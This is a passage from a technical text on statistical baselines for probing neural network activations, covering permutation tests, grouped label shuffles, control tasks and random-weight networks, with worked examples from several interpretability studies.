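*From Behavior to Mechanism* shows how much work a complete permutation test can involve. In it, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave language models 100 prompts that conflicted mildly with commonly trained values, for instance by asking for the wrong tone in an ordinary situation. Llama-3.3-70B answered 58 and responded to the other 42 with a clarifying question. The probe's task was to predict which prompts would get a question, using the activations at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything.

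Each of the 100 prompts had 8,192 activations. Jalal-Kamali scored the probe by five-fold cross-validation and chose the penalty on large weights by nested cross-validation. The permutation test repeated this whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, for 200 shuffles of the labels at every fourth layer. With 20 layers tested, that came to 4,000 runs.

Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. It levelled off between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards, with a peak of 0.866. From layer 16 on, accuracy was higher with the true labels than with any of the 200 shuffles, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

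Jalal-Kamali reports results above the permutation null only from layer 4 onwards, so not at layer 0. If the predictions at layer 0 were independent guesses, its score of 0.63 would be about 2.6 standard errors above chance (p = 0.005). A binomial test would therefore have made layer 0 look as convincing as the later layers did in the permutation test.

### Retraining the network on shuffled labels

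Training a network on shuffled labels tests whether learning the original task made a property readable from the network's activations. Suppose a network has learned to sort photographs into cats and dogs, and a probe can read the animal's fur colour from its activations. A researcher could shuffle the cat and dog labels, train a new network on them, and then train a new probe on its activations using the true fur colours. If the new probe does just as well, learning to tell cats from dogs is not what made fur colour readable. Shuffling the probe's labels couldn't reveal this, because fur colour is related to the activations of both networks.

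This approach works only for networks that learn from labels. A language model usually learns to predict the next token in a text, which supplies both the inputs and the right answers. Shuffling the answers would scramble the text, so the new model would differ from the original in its inputs as well as its task. The approach also takes a lot of compute, because each draw from the null distribution requires training a whole network.

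*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) made a related comparison using two meaningful tasks instead of shuffled labels. Small networks read sequences containing two types of bracket. One group learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and another learned to predict nesting depth. Jiang probed both groups for that bracket type, on test cases chosen so that bracket counts and recent tokens didn't help. At the third of four layers, the probe's accuracy was 0.961 for transformers trained on bracket type and 0.543 for those trained on depth, where chance was 0.5. The networks had the same design and inputs, so the difference must come from what they learned to predict.

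### Shuffling whole groups

Exchangeability fails if a shuffle produces labels that could never have occurred. In the earlier case of 100 sentences with ten tokens each, shuffling the 1,000 token labels separately would give most sentences a mixture of positive and negative labels. The null distribution would then be too narrow, like the binomial one. Shuffling the 100 sentence labels and giving each sentence's new label to all its tokens avoids this problem.

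Shuffling labels by whole group also accounts for leaks between training and test data. If tokens from one sentence end up in different folds, a probe may score well by memorising that sentence's label. It can do the same when labels are shuffled between whole sentences, so the leak raises the null scores as well as the true score. Shuffling each token's label separately removes the leak from the null distribution but not from the true score, which makes the result look significant.

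Jiang used a grouped shuffle as a control for the bracket networks. Each sequence has a label at every position, such as the current nesting depth, and consecutive labels depend on each other. Jiang therefore kept each sequence's list of labels intact and gave the whole list to another sequence. The probes trained on these labels scored about as well as a guess based only on position:

| Property | Uniform guessing | Guessing from position | Probes on shuffled lists |
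|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a string of bits | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.498–0.502 |
| Bracket depth, 11 possible values | 0.091 | 0.242 | 0.242–0.243 |
| Running order of three objects, 6 possible orders | 0.167 | 0.177 | 0.175–0.179 |

Depth depends heavily on position. The first bracket has to open, so the depth after it is always 1, and after any odd number of brackets the depth is odd. A probe that had learned only this would score more than twice the uniform chance level. Shuffling whole lists preserves the relationship between position and depth, so the null distribution includes it, whereas shuffling every label separately would have destroyed it. The probes on the true labels scored at least 0.938 once the networks had fully processed the sequence, far above any of these baselines. Jiang ran only ten permutations, which could not give a p-value below 1/11, so the control is better understood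 as a baseline than as a significance test.

For statements paired with their negations, the appropriate shuffle swaps the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. Each statement and its negation then keep opposite labels, and a careless split that lowers the true accuracy below 50% also lowers the shuffled scores.

Grouping can leave very few possible shuffles. If the sentences come from six documents, three in each class, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Reversing all six labels normally leaves a probe's accuracy unchanged, so the best score occurs at least twice and the p-value can't go below 2/20, or 0.10. With eight documents, four in each class, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03. Adding more sentences from the same documents doesn't lower the minimum.

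### Control tasks measure memorisation

Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random tag, has a different purpose from a permutation test. If a researcher shuffled part-of-speech tags across a text, "run" might be tagged as a noun in one sentence and a preposition in the next, so a probe would have no consistent rule to learn. In a control task, "run" always has the same tag, so a probe that can identify the word can memorise its tag. The highest possible accuracy on a control task is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

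A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Reducing that layer to ten units cut control accuracy to 80.6% while accuracy on real tags stayed at about 97%, so selectivity rose to 16.6. A control task can therefore help a researcher choose a probe that is less able to memorise.

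Hewitt and Liang built another control task for predicting which word each word depends on grammatically. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. This means that the probe could learn an arbitrary rule for each word about as well as the real grammar. It doesn't mean that the real result was below chance or that ELMo's activations held no grammar.

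Selectivity is not a p-value, and it has no agreed threshold. Control accuracy also doesn't measure how much of the real accuracy comes from memorising, since a probe that could memorise may still have found a simpler pattern in the real labels. Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity.

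Jiang calls the comparison with shuffled label lists "selectivity". No token keeps a fixed label when the lists are shuffled, so this control does not measure how well a probe can memorise labels for individual tokens.

### When the input gives the label away

A permutation test shows that the labels are related to the activations, but not that the network computed the property. Shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the input, including those that existed before the network processed it.

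Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, studied nine models that answer questions about images. For 1,000 questions, they replaced the image with a black one or with random noise, and trained linear probes to tell the activations for real images from those for the replacements. At the best layer, accuracy was at least 0.99 in every model. As a control, they took the activations for real images in three of the models and randomly gave half of them one label and half the other. The three models' average accuracies across layers were between 0.478 and 0.486, and no layer exceeded 0.53. The control used a single random labelling, so it doesn't provide a null distribution, but a gap that large leaves little doubt that the labels matter.

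However, the labels were already obvious from the pixels. A program that measured average brightness could separate black images from ordinary photographs, and one that compared neighbouring pixels could pick out the noise. A probe can succeed as long as the network passes on some trace of these differences. High probe accuracy was also a poor guide to behaviour, since the models invented answers about the black image anywhere from 1.1% to 99.4% of the time. Hong and Quan conclude only that the activations carry a signal that the image is missing. They don't claim that the activations contain the answer to the question, or that the models use the signal.

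Their control also missed a grouping problem. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the probe started at an accuracy of 0.19, which the paper describes as chance. With 1,000 items in each class, chance is 0.5, and 0.19 is nearly 28 standard errors below it. This is probably because the model brings in the image only after its first layers. Until then, a question produces the same activations with the real image as with the black one, but the two have opposite labels, as with a statement and its negation. Swapping labels within these pairs would have produced similarly low shuffled scores. The control could not produce them because it used random labels on real images alone, a data set with no such pairs.

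In Jalal-Kamali's study, the prompts alone accounted for only part of the probe's accuracy. A probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72 when predicting which prompts the larger model would answer with a clarifying question. Some prompts were more ambiguous than others, and the small model's activations reflected that. The probe on the larger model scored about 14 points higher, but part of this margin may come from a more detailed representation of the same prompts.

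To test whether the larger model used the information, Jalal-Kamali took the average difference between its activations for the two kinds of prompt and added it at layer 40 in varying amounts. As the amount went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the share of 50 test prompts on which the model asked a clarifying question rose from 0% to 86%. Removing the direction of this difference from every layer reduced the number of questions from 21 to 9, while removing a random direction reduced it only to 19.

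## What does a null built from random-weight models account for?

A random-weight null keeps the inputs and true labels but replaces the learned weights with random ones, so its scores include whatever a probe can get from the input through an untrained network. A shuffled-label null can't separate this from what the network learned, because shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the input. In the invented example, the shuffled-label null centres on 0.500 and the random-weight null on 0.600, so 0.100 of the trained network's 0.120 advantage over guessing is available without training the network.

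### Why untrained networks support good probes

A probe on a random-weight model can beat chance partly because random layers preserve word identity. A language model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In an untrained model these numbers are random, but each token still has its own list. With 768 numbers per token, the cosine between two random embeddings (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so a probe can easily tell the tokens apart. It can learn from its own training data that "dog" is usually a noun. Later layers mix in the neighbouring tokens, which lets the probe learn that "run" is usually a noun after "the".

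Zhang and Bowman measured how much accuracy a probe can get this way. They ran text through untrained LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time, and trained probes with one hidden layer on the activations. They compared the results with those for a language model trained on 63 million sentences. These are the accuracies at the first layer, with ranges covering two sets of random weights:

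| Task and share of the probe's training data | Most common tag for each word | Untrained network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all | 89.9% | 93.7–93.8% | 96.7% |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.5–90.6% | 96.0% |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| 1,327 grammatical tags, all | 71.6% | 85.3–85.4% | 93.0% |
| 1,327 grammatical tags, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
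| 1,327 grammatical tags, 1% | 62.3% | 60.9–62.0% | 83.9% |

With all the data, the language model beat the untrained network by only about 3 points on parts of speech and 8 points on the finer tags. With 1% of the data, the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most common tag, while the language model kept most of its accuracy.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word from the activations at a single position. Untrained networks did better on this task than every trained one. The trained networks supported better tagging even though they kept less information about exactly which words were nearby, so memorising neighbours can't explain their advantage. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* suggests that probes on transformers,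 the design behind most current language models, may also memorise word combinations.

The other reason is that many random features make classes easier to separate with a linear probe. Suppose one activation, a, is 1 if a review contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and another, b, is 1 if it contains "bad" and 0 if it contains "good". The review is negative when exactly one of them is 1, as in "not good" or "bad". No weighted sum of a and b separates the negative reviews from the positive ones. But if the model also has a unit that computes h = max(0, a + b − 1), then a + b − 2h is 1 for "not good" and "bad" and 0 for "good" and "not bad", so a linear probe can classify all four. Almost any random unit would also work, as long as its response to the two words together isn't just the sum of its responses to each.

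Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how the number of features affects separability. For N items in general position, meaning without special coincidences such as three points on a line, the share of all two-class labellings that a linear probe with d activations and a constant can separate perfectly is:

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

For 1,000 items, this probability is practically zero with 300 activations, exactly one half with 499, and practically one with 768. A probe that fits the training labels may still predict poorly on new items. But random layers tend to keep similar inputs close together, so a pattern the probe finds in the training items can carry over to new ones.

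Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, put this idea to use. They took word embeddings that had already been trained and combined them into sentence representations of 4,096 numbers using only random weights. On a task of classifying questions by type, a probe on the pooled 300-number word embeddings scored 81.5%. After a random projection to 4,096 numbers, it scored 88.8%. (Multiplying by a random matrix doesn't by itself let a linear probe draw any new boundary. That takes a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero or keeping the largest value across the words.)

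Across ten tasks, the best random encoder averaged only 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on a large set of labelled sentence pairs. It averaged 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train, although SkipThought used older word embeddings. Random encoders did best when the answer depended on particular words. A random projection that ignored word order scored 97.1% at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, compared with 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought. Training helped more when order mattered. At detecting whether two clauses had been swapped, the random projection scored 54.1%, a random LSTM 63.1%, InferSent 65.8% and SkipThought 68.9%.

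### Ways to build a random-weight model

Wieting and Kiela's random-weight models kept trained embeddings, while Zhang and Bowman's had random ones, so beating them supports different claims. The table lists the main ways to build a random-weight model. A block is one of the repeated units that make up a transformer.

| What the researcher changes | What stays as in the trained network | What a higher trained score suggests |
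|---|---|---|
| Redraws all weights from the distribution used to start training | Architecture and inputs | Training helped somewhere in the network |
| Redraws all weights with the learned mean and variance of each weight matrix | Architecture, inputs and typical size of the weights | Training did more than change the size of the weights |
| Scrambles the learned weights within each matrix | Architecture, inputs and every value in each matrix, including rare large ones | The arrangement of the learned weights matters |
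| Redraws everything except the embeddings | Architecture, inputs and learned word embeddings | Training the later layers helped |
| Resets one block | All learned weights outside that block | The block's learned weights matter, or later blocks rely on its usual output |

The size of the weights affects attention, the step in a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. The model scores each pair of tokens by multiplying the outputs of two weight matrices. Doubling the weights in both matrices quadruples the scores, which can turn nearly even attention into attention focused on a few tokens. Two random networks with the same architecture may therefore mix information across tokens quite differently if one has weights redrawn at their initial scale and the other has weights redrawn at their learned scale.

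*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists partly trained checkpoints and random rotations among the possible nulls. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training, so comparing it with the final network shows whether the rest of the training helped. Rotating the activations at the probed layer is cheap, but it can't serve as a null for a linear probe that the researcher refits. If R is the rotation, w the probe's weights and x the activations, then

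$$w \cdot x = (Rw) \cdot (Rx)$$

and Rw has the same length as w, so the usual penalty on squared weights doesn't change either. The refitted probe gets exactly the same accuracy. Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual activations, such as a claim that one particular unit responds to anger.

### What has to match

A random-weight model is matched if it differs from the trained one only in its weights. The two must have the same architecture, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), pooling method (which combines the activations of several tokens into one list), layer, data, probe and tuning procedure.

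Small differences in how the trained and random encoders are implemented can change the score by nearly as much as training does. InferSent's published score on product reviews was 86.3%, but its pooling handled padding, the filler that makes sentences equally long, in a non-standard way. Wieting and Kiela retrained it with the padding fixed and got 83.4%. Their best random encoder scored 80.0%, so the fix reduced the gain over random weights from 6.3 to 3.4 points.

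The layer matters because architecture alone can make some layers easier to probe than others. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks, probes predicted parts of speech about 3 points more accurately from the first layer than from the second. Most of their trained networks showed the same pattern. Without the untrained comparison, a researcher might have thought the networks learned it. The amount of probe data also matters. Trained networks outperformed untrained ones on the 1,327 tags by about 8 points with all the probe data and by over 20 points with 1% of it.

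Matched tuning means repeating the same search for every network rather than reusing the setting that worked best for the trained one. If a random network's activations are a tenth as large as the trained network's, a probe needs weights ten times as large to make the same predictions, and its penalty on squared weights is a hundred times higher. Reusing the trained network's penalty coefficient would then lower the random networks' scores and make training look more useful than it was. More tuning can also favour the random networks. Wieting and Kiela found that one of their three types of random encoder beat the other two on most tasks, mainly, they believe, because it had more settings to tune.

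### What the comparison accounts for and misses

A matched random-weight null accounts for probe accuracy that comes from information in the input, the architecture, the number of activations or the probe's capacity, because these are the same for the trained and random networks. If a probe can reach 60% by memorising words, it can usually do so on either network. Random-weight models are also a useful check outside probing. *The Dead Salmons* cites work in which sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can try to name, found apparently interpretable features in random transformers.

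The null does not account for surface cues that training makes easier for a probe to read. Wieting and Kiela probed for sentence length, divided into six ranges. A random LSTM with almost the same design as InferSent scored 72.8%, while InferSent scored 80.6%. If angry emails tend to be longer, a probe for anger could beat the random-weight null because length is easier to read from the trained network, even if that network had learned nothing about anger. To rule this out, the researcher needs data in which length and anger are unrelated, or a baseline that uses length alone.

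Trained and random activations can also differ in scale and geometry, which affects how well a given probe works on them. Neither score shows whether the network uses the property. Testing this requires an intervention, such as Jalal-Kamali's experiment, in which adding a direction to the activations changed the model's answers.

### Why the p-value is rarely exact

A researcher can compute a p-value as in a permutation test, using random-weight networks in place of shuffles. This Monte Carlo p-value is exact if the trained network is exchangeable with the random ones.

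With shuffled labels, the null hypothesis guarantees exchangeability, because unrelated labels could have come in any order. The corresponding hypothesis for weights is that the trained network's weights are another draw from the random distribution. The p-value is exact under that hypothesis, but we already know the hypothesis is false because the network was trained.

The hypothesis worth testing is that training didn't make the property easier to predict. This can be true even when exchangeability fails. In the invented example, the random networks' scores have a mean of 0.600 and a standard deviation of 0.012. Suppose that networks trained from different starting weights also average 0.600, but with a standard deviation of 0.024. Training then brings no gain on average, but if both distributions are normal, about 21% of trained networks will score above the cutoff for the top 5% of random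 networks, which is a false positive rate of 21%. If training made the scores less variable, the false positive rate would be below 5%.

Drawing more random networks doesn't solve this problem, because it only makes the estimate of the random distribution more precise. The researcher needs several trained networks to see how much their scores vary. That is practical for small models, but the largest language models are usually trained only once. For these, the p-value is best read as describing how unusual one network's score would be among random networks. It can't show that training the model again would give the same advantage.

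### A reference point for training

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) takes this more modest view, describing random-weight models as "a matched reference for what training adds" rather than as a chance level. Parra studied whether language models need to learn from human language for their activations to predict the brain activity of people reading or listening to it. The probe was a regression from activations to recorded brain responses, scored by the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out data.

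Parra trained 25 copies of a small version of the language model GPT-2, five on each of five kinds of text. One was simple English stories, and the other four were Python, C, assembly language and machine code. Three more copies kept their random weights. All 28 used the same architecture and tokenizer. These are their average scores over all twelve blocks:

| Brain data | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English stories |
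|---|---|---|---|
| Scans during reading, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Scans during reading, 1,000 sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Scans while listening to stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrode recordings during word-by-word reading | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On the first two data sets, training on code barely improved predictions of brain activity over random weights, while training on English improved them by 0.057 and 0.051. In the electrode recordings, even training on English brought no improvement. Comparing the code models with zero instead would make them seem to have learned something that helps predict brain activity.

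The statistical evidence for the English gains is weaker than their size suggests, because there were only three random networks. With one trained network, the Monte Carlo p-value could not go below 1/4. Parra had five trained networks, and all five beat all three random ones on both data sets. Three of eight networks can be chosen in 56 ways, so a two-sided rank test gives p = 2/56, or 0.036. But Parra's main analysis, which compared means and corrected for twelve tests, gave p = 0.145 for both gains. The English models beat the code models by about as much (0.053 and 0.059), and that difference was clearly significant because the comparison included 20 code models.

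### Which part of training made the difference?

A result that beats random weights shows that training helped, but it doesn't show what the network learned that made the difference. Parra's code models were trained with the same procedure as the English models but didn't get the same benefit, so training on just any text isn't enough to produce it.

Another control replaced every content word in the stories with an invented word, always the same one, before training. Three blocks of the resulting models scored 0.115 on average, compared with 0.107 for models trained on the original stories. The English advantage therefore does not require familiar word forms. Shuffling the words within each sentence also produced no detectable drop, though each condition had only three models. Which regularities in English matter is still unknown, and comparing trained models with random ones would not have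 raised the question.

Parra's transplants show why resetting a single block is hard to interpret. On the 243-sentence data, the English donor model scored 0.114 at one of its later blocks. Copying all twelve of its blocks into a code model, while keeping the code model's embeddings, gave about 0.07 in three cases and −0.01 in the fourth. When Parra also copied the English embeddings, four blocks were enough to reach the donor's level. The English blocks clearly contained something useful, but it didn't work with embeddings they hadn't been trained with. Similarly, if resetting a block lowers the score, the block may have held the information, or the later blocks may be unable to handle its new output.

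The random networks also had a very different geometry. Parra estimated how many directions carry much of the variation in the activations, using the variances λᵢ along their principal axes:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimension of the activations equals k when k directions have equal variance and the rest have none. It was 83 in the first block of the random networks and 62 in the last, but it rose to only about 26 in the English models and stayed at two or three in the machine-code models. Compressing the activations to their 16 strongest directions before probing will therefore probably discard more of the variation in the random networks than in the English ones. The random networks may then score lower because of the compression, even if their full activations hold just as much information about the labels.

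### When normalisation decides the result

In some studies, untrained networks appear to do better than trained ones. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared small image networks with brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures. It used representational similarity analysis, which fits no probe. This method measures how different each pair of pictures is in the network's activations and in the brain responses, then correlates the two sets of differences. At V1, the first area of the cortex to process what we see, the untrained network scored 0.053, and the same network scored 0.022 after standard training.

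The advantage depended on image size. The network had been trained on images 32 pixels wide, but the comparison used images 224 pixels wide. At 32 pixels, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.045 and 0.046. The untrained score was also not hard to reach, since using only each picture's brightness, as a single number, gave a score of 0.054.

The untrained network's advantage also depended on normalisation. The study measured the difference between two pictures by how weakly their activation patterns correlated across units. If some units are highly active for every picture, that shared profile affects every comparison. In a re-test with a closely related set of networks, the untrained network was ahead by 0.030. Standardising each unit to the same mean and spread across the pictures put it behind by 0.011. With a different distance measure, however, its advantage remained.

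Leutenegger followed this up in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026). Among 28 ways of analysing the original scans, 5 favoured the untrained network, 9 favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive. In a second data set with eight people, none of the 28 favoured the untrained network when the brain data were normalised in the standard way. When the brain responses kept the profile common to all pictures, only one of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network, which was ahead in all eight people and by 0.116 on average. Most of the structure in that analysis came from how strongly the brain responded to each picture overall, and removing this structure eliminated the advantage.

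In a regression from activations to brain responses, which is much closer to a probe, the trained network did better in both data sets. A simple baseline using brightness and contrast still beat every network. This evidence comes from one researcher revising his own result, and it needs independent replication. But the revision went against his original claim, and he reports that 24 of the 88 predictions he had fixed in advance failed.

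The regression result is encouraging for probing. A linear probe's constant term can absorb a fixed offset in any activation, so a profile shared by all inputs is less of a problem. Differences in scale still matter because of the penalty on large weights. Standardising each activation on the training folds, separately for each network, removes the simplest of these differences.

In the first study, Leutenegger compared the untrained network with networks trained under four learning rules. Two of them started from the same distribution of weights as the untrained network, but the other two started from weights about 2.4 times as large. The untrained network was not a matched null for those two, because any difference from it could come from the initial scale instead of learning.

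### When random networks have no score

A random-weight null can also fail to produce any scores. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) studied language models trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. An attention head in such a model divides each amino acid's attention among the others in shares that add up to 1. Vig and colleagues took all shares above 0.3 and calculated what percentage linked two amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds. In the best head of one model, 44.7% did, compared with 1.3% of all amino acid pairs.

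Vig and colleagues considered two null models, one with random weights and one trained on shuffled protein sequences. Neither gave any amino acid a share of attention above the 0.3 cutoff, so there was nothing to count. This is unsurprising for random weights, which usually spread attention almost evenly. In a chain of 300 amino acids, each would get a share of about 0.003, roughly a hundredth of the cutoff. The researchers concluded that strong attention doesn't arise by chance, but that this doesn't show whether it falls on the right pairs.

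Instead, they kept the trained model and randomly rearranged the attention shares that each amino acid gave to the others. This preserves how focused the attention is and breaks only the link to particular positions. One comparison measured the largest share of attention that any head gave to aspartic acid, which makes up 5.8% of the amino acids. That share was 79.9% in the trained model and 10.7% after the rearrangement. The 10.7% is above 5.8% partly because it is the highest of 144 heads. The comparison shows that the trained heads focus on specific amino acids, but it can't separate the effect of learning from that of architecture, because the rearranged shares still come from a trained model.

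A different measure could have kept the random-weight null usable. Vig and colleagues also describe a version of their score that weights every pair by its share of attention, with no cutoff. A random network gets a score on that version, probably close to 1.3%, the share of pairs that touch.

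## What happens to reported findings when the null is changed?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* opens with the result that the activations of a BERT with random weights can predict whether a film review is positive. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb reviews through the random network and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with sentiment. A simple probe also predicted sentiment well above chance in cross-validation.

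The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the significance test by chance. The BERT demonstration deliberately omits the same correction, which may explain some of the correlated components.

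The probe's success probably has a different cause. The salmon's brain took in nothing from the photographs, whereas the random BERT received the words of every review. "Awful" and "wonderful" have different random embeddings, and averaging over tokens keeps a rough record of which words occurred. Because the labels and the activations really are related, neither a correction for many tests nor a shuffled-label null would remove the result. It would still be wrong to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment, and a null has to include the information in the words to rule out that conclusion.

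### Three tests against random networks

*The Dead Salmons* then compares each trained network with 100 random-weight versions of itself, using the Monte Carlo p-value. At a threshold of 0.05, a layer passes if at most four of the 100 random networks match or beat it. All three experiments use ten-fold cross-validation.

| Property | Network | Data | Weights redrawn | Layers that beat the random networks |
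|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 1,000 sentences | All | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | 500 sentences | All | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Place names | All except the embeddings | Final layers |

On sentiment, probes on every layer beat chance, but none beat the random networks. This fits Wieting and Kiela's finding that random encoders do best when the answer depends on particular words.

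The researchers caution that a layer may carry the information even if it fails the test. The random networks in this experiment also carried some of it, since probes could predict sentiment from them.

For parts of speech, the researchers trained one logistic regression per layer to cover every token and every tag. Layers both inside and outside the middle of BERT beat the usual baseline, which gives every token the most common tag. Even a probe on a random network can beat that baseline by learning each word's usual tag. Only the middle layers passed when compared with random networks, and by much smaller margins. Earlier work had also found that part-of-speech accuracy peaks in those layers.

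The early and late layers of BERT failed even though the small data set should have favoured the trained network. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, untrained networks fell furthest behind when the probe had little training data.

The third experiment used a data set of place names from Gurnee and Tegmark, who argued in 2024 that language models represent space and time. The researchers averaged the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, over the tokens of each name and trained a regression to predict the place's coordinates. They scored the regression by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it predicts. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for always guessing the average location.

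The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 null standard deviations above guessing, so they already contained some learned information about geography. For the null, the researchers kept these embeddings and randomised every block after them. R² in these random-block networks fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. Most of the signal probably survived because each transformer block adds its output to the activations it receives, so the original embedding remains part of the sum. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 null standard deviations above the random-block networks.

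The figures 100 and 25 come from different layers and measure different things. The random-block versions keep the trained network's embeddings, so comparing them with the trained network at that layer cannot show a difference, however much geography the embeddings contain. This null tests only whether the trained blocks do better than random ones. Testing whether the model learned anything about places from training would require redrawing the embeddings too.

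The researchers conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry in its embeddings. The score of 25 isn't enough to show this, because the random blocks had damaged the signal. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random blocks' 0.38 and still predict locations less well than the embeddings did. To show that the blocks add geographical information in a form that the regression can read, a layer has to beat 0.45. (An earlier version of the paper gives 0.12 for the embeddings, which doesn't fit its own description of a decrease to 0.38.)

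That version also used only 20 random networks, so a layer had to beat all of them to get a p-value below 0.05. The verdicts were the same as with 100 networks.

The random BERT from the opening example would still pass this test up to 5% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, because it is exchangeable with the 100 other random BERTs. The researchers therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that no dead-salmon artifacts can remain when the null redraws every weight. Still, the test is designed to keep false positives to that 5% limit, whereas a comparison with guessing could find an effect in nearly every random BERT, given enough reviews.

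### When the network has to compute the answer

Some findings stay almost the same when the null is changed. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow a chain of links. Each prompt lists the links of a cycle of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. If the cycle runs 3, 11, 6, 2, 9 and so on, the answer for four hops from node 3 is 9. They trained linear probes on the activations just before the answer to predict each node along the way. Training never directly rewarded the transformers for representing the intermediate nodes.

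Surface cues barely help here because every prompt has a new cycle. A probe that used only the starting node could rule out that node, which would raise its accuracy from 1/16 (6.3%) to 1/15 (6.7%).

The main networks were "looped", meaning they passed the activations through the same block of layers several times. Sesodia and colleagues counted a node as decodable when the probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. In one network that used a four-layer block eight times, the first hop became decodable after 8 layers of computation, the second after 11, the third after 15 and the answer after 16. In another looped network, the probe's advantage over the shuffled-label probe peaked between 0.95 and 0.97 for all four nodes.

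Probes on an untrained looped network stayed within 0.008 of chance everywhere. The researchers take this as evidence that the signal comes from the trained weights. They are surely right about the source, but the control may have been unable to give any other result. Their looped networks start training with the output weights of every attention and feed-forward step set to zero, so initially no layer adds anything to the activations. The token just before the answer is always a space. If the untrained control started the same way, its activations at that position were identical for every prompt, and no probe could have beaten chance there.

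Another of their networks gives a more useful comparison. It had 32 separate layers instead of a repeated block. At the learning rate used for most of the looped networks, it failed to learn the task, answering only 7% to 17% of four-hop questions correctly. Training had changed its weights, and it could move information between tokens, but no node after the first hop ever became decodable. The first became decodable only from layer 27 onwards, in four of the five networks trained this way. The later nodes seem to become decodable only when a network has learned to find them.

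The shuffled-label probes are harder to explain. Their highest accuracy was 0.19, three times the chance level of 1/16. With about 5,000 test questions, that is some 37 standard errors above chance, and Sesodia and colleagues give no reason for it.

One possible explanation is that these probes were trained on shuffled labels but tested on the true ones. In a trained network, the activations for each of the 16 nodes may form a tight group. By chance, one shuffled label will be slightly more common than the others within each group, and the probe will tend to give that label to the whole group. On average, one of the 16 groups gets its correct label this way, but sometimes three do, which gives an accuracy of 3/16, or 0.1875. If the groups get their labels independently, the null standard deviation is about 0.06, or 18 times the binomial value, and three or more matches occur about 7% of the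 time. Over the many combinations of layer and hop, a few scores near 0.19 would be unsurprising. These scores would not undermine the main result, since the probes trained on true labels scored far higher.

Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, also found that trained networks did far better than random ones. They fine-tuned BART, a language model, to turn short lists of facts into sentences. Each fact links two entities, such as a person and a birthplace. The model sometimes left an entity out. They probed the encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, to see whether its activations predicted which entities the text would omit.

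The best probe, a two-layer network, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on omissions that human annotators had identified. With five randomly initialised encoders, the average was 0.49 (standard deviation 0.02). Five random encoders can't give a Monte Carlo p-value below 1/6, but a gap of 0.28 is hard to attribute to the random draw of weights.

Probes trained on shuffled labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an F-score of zero for omissions, so they almost always predicted "mentioned", the more common label. Faille and colleagues conclude that their real probe was not just memorising the training set. The control gives little support for this, because a probe that almost never predicts the rarer label shows little about how well it could memorise.

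The random encoders fail here partly because the labels mark what the trained model omitted, and the random encoders played no part in writing the texts. They could still have helped a probe if the trained model always omitted the same entities, because the probe could then memorise their names. Faille and colleagues checked this by testing the probe on entities that the model mentioned in some texts and omitted in others. Balanced accuracy was still 0.74, so the identity of the entity can't account for most of the result.

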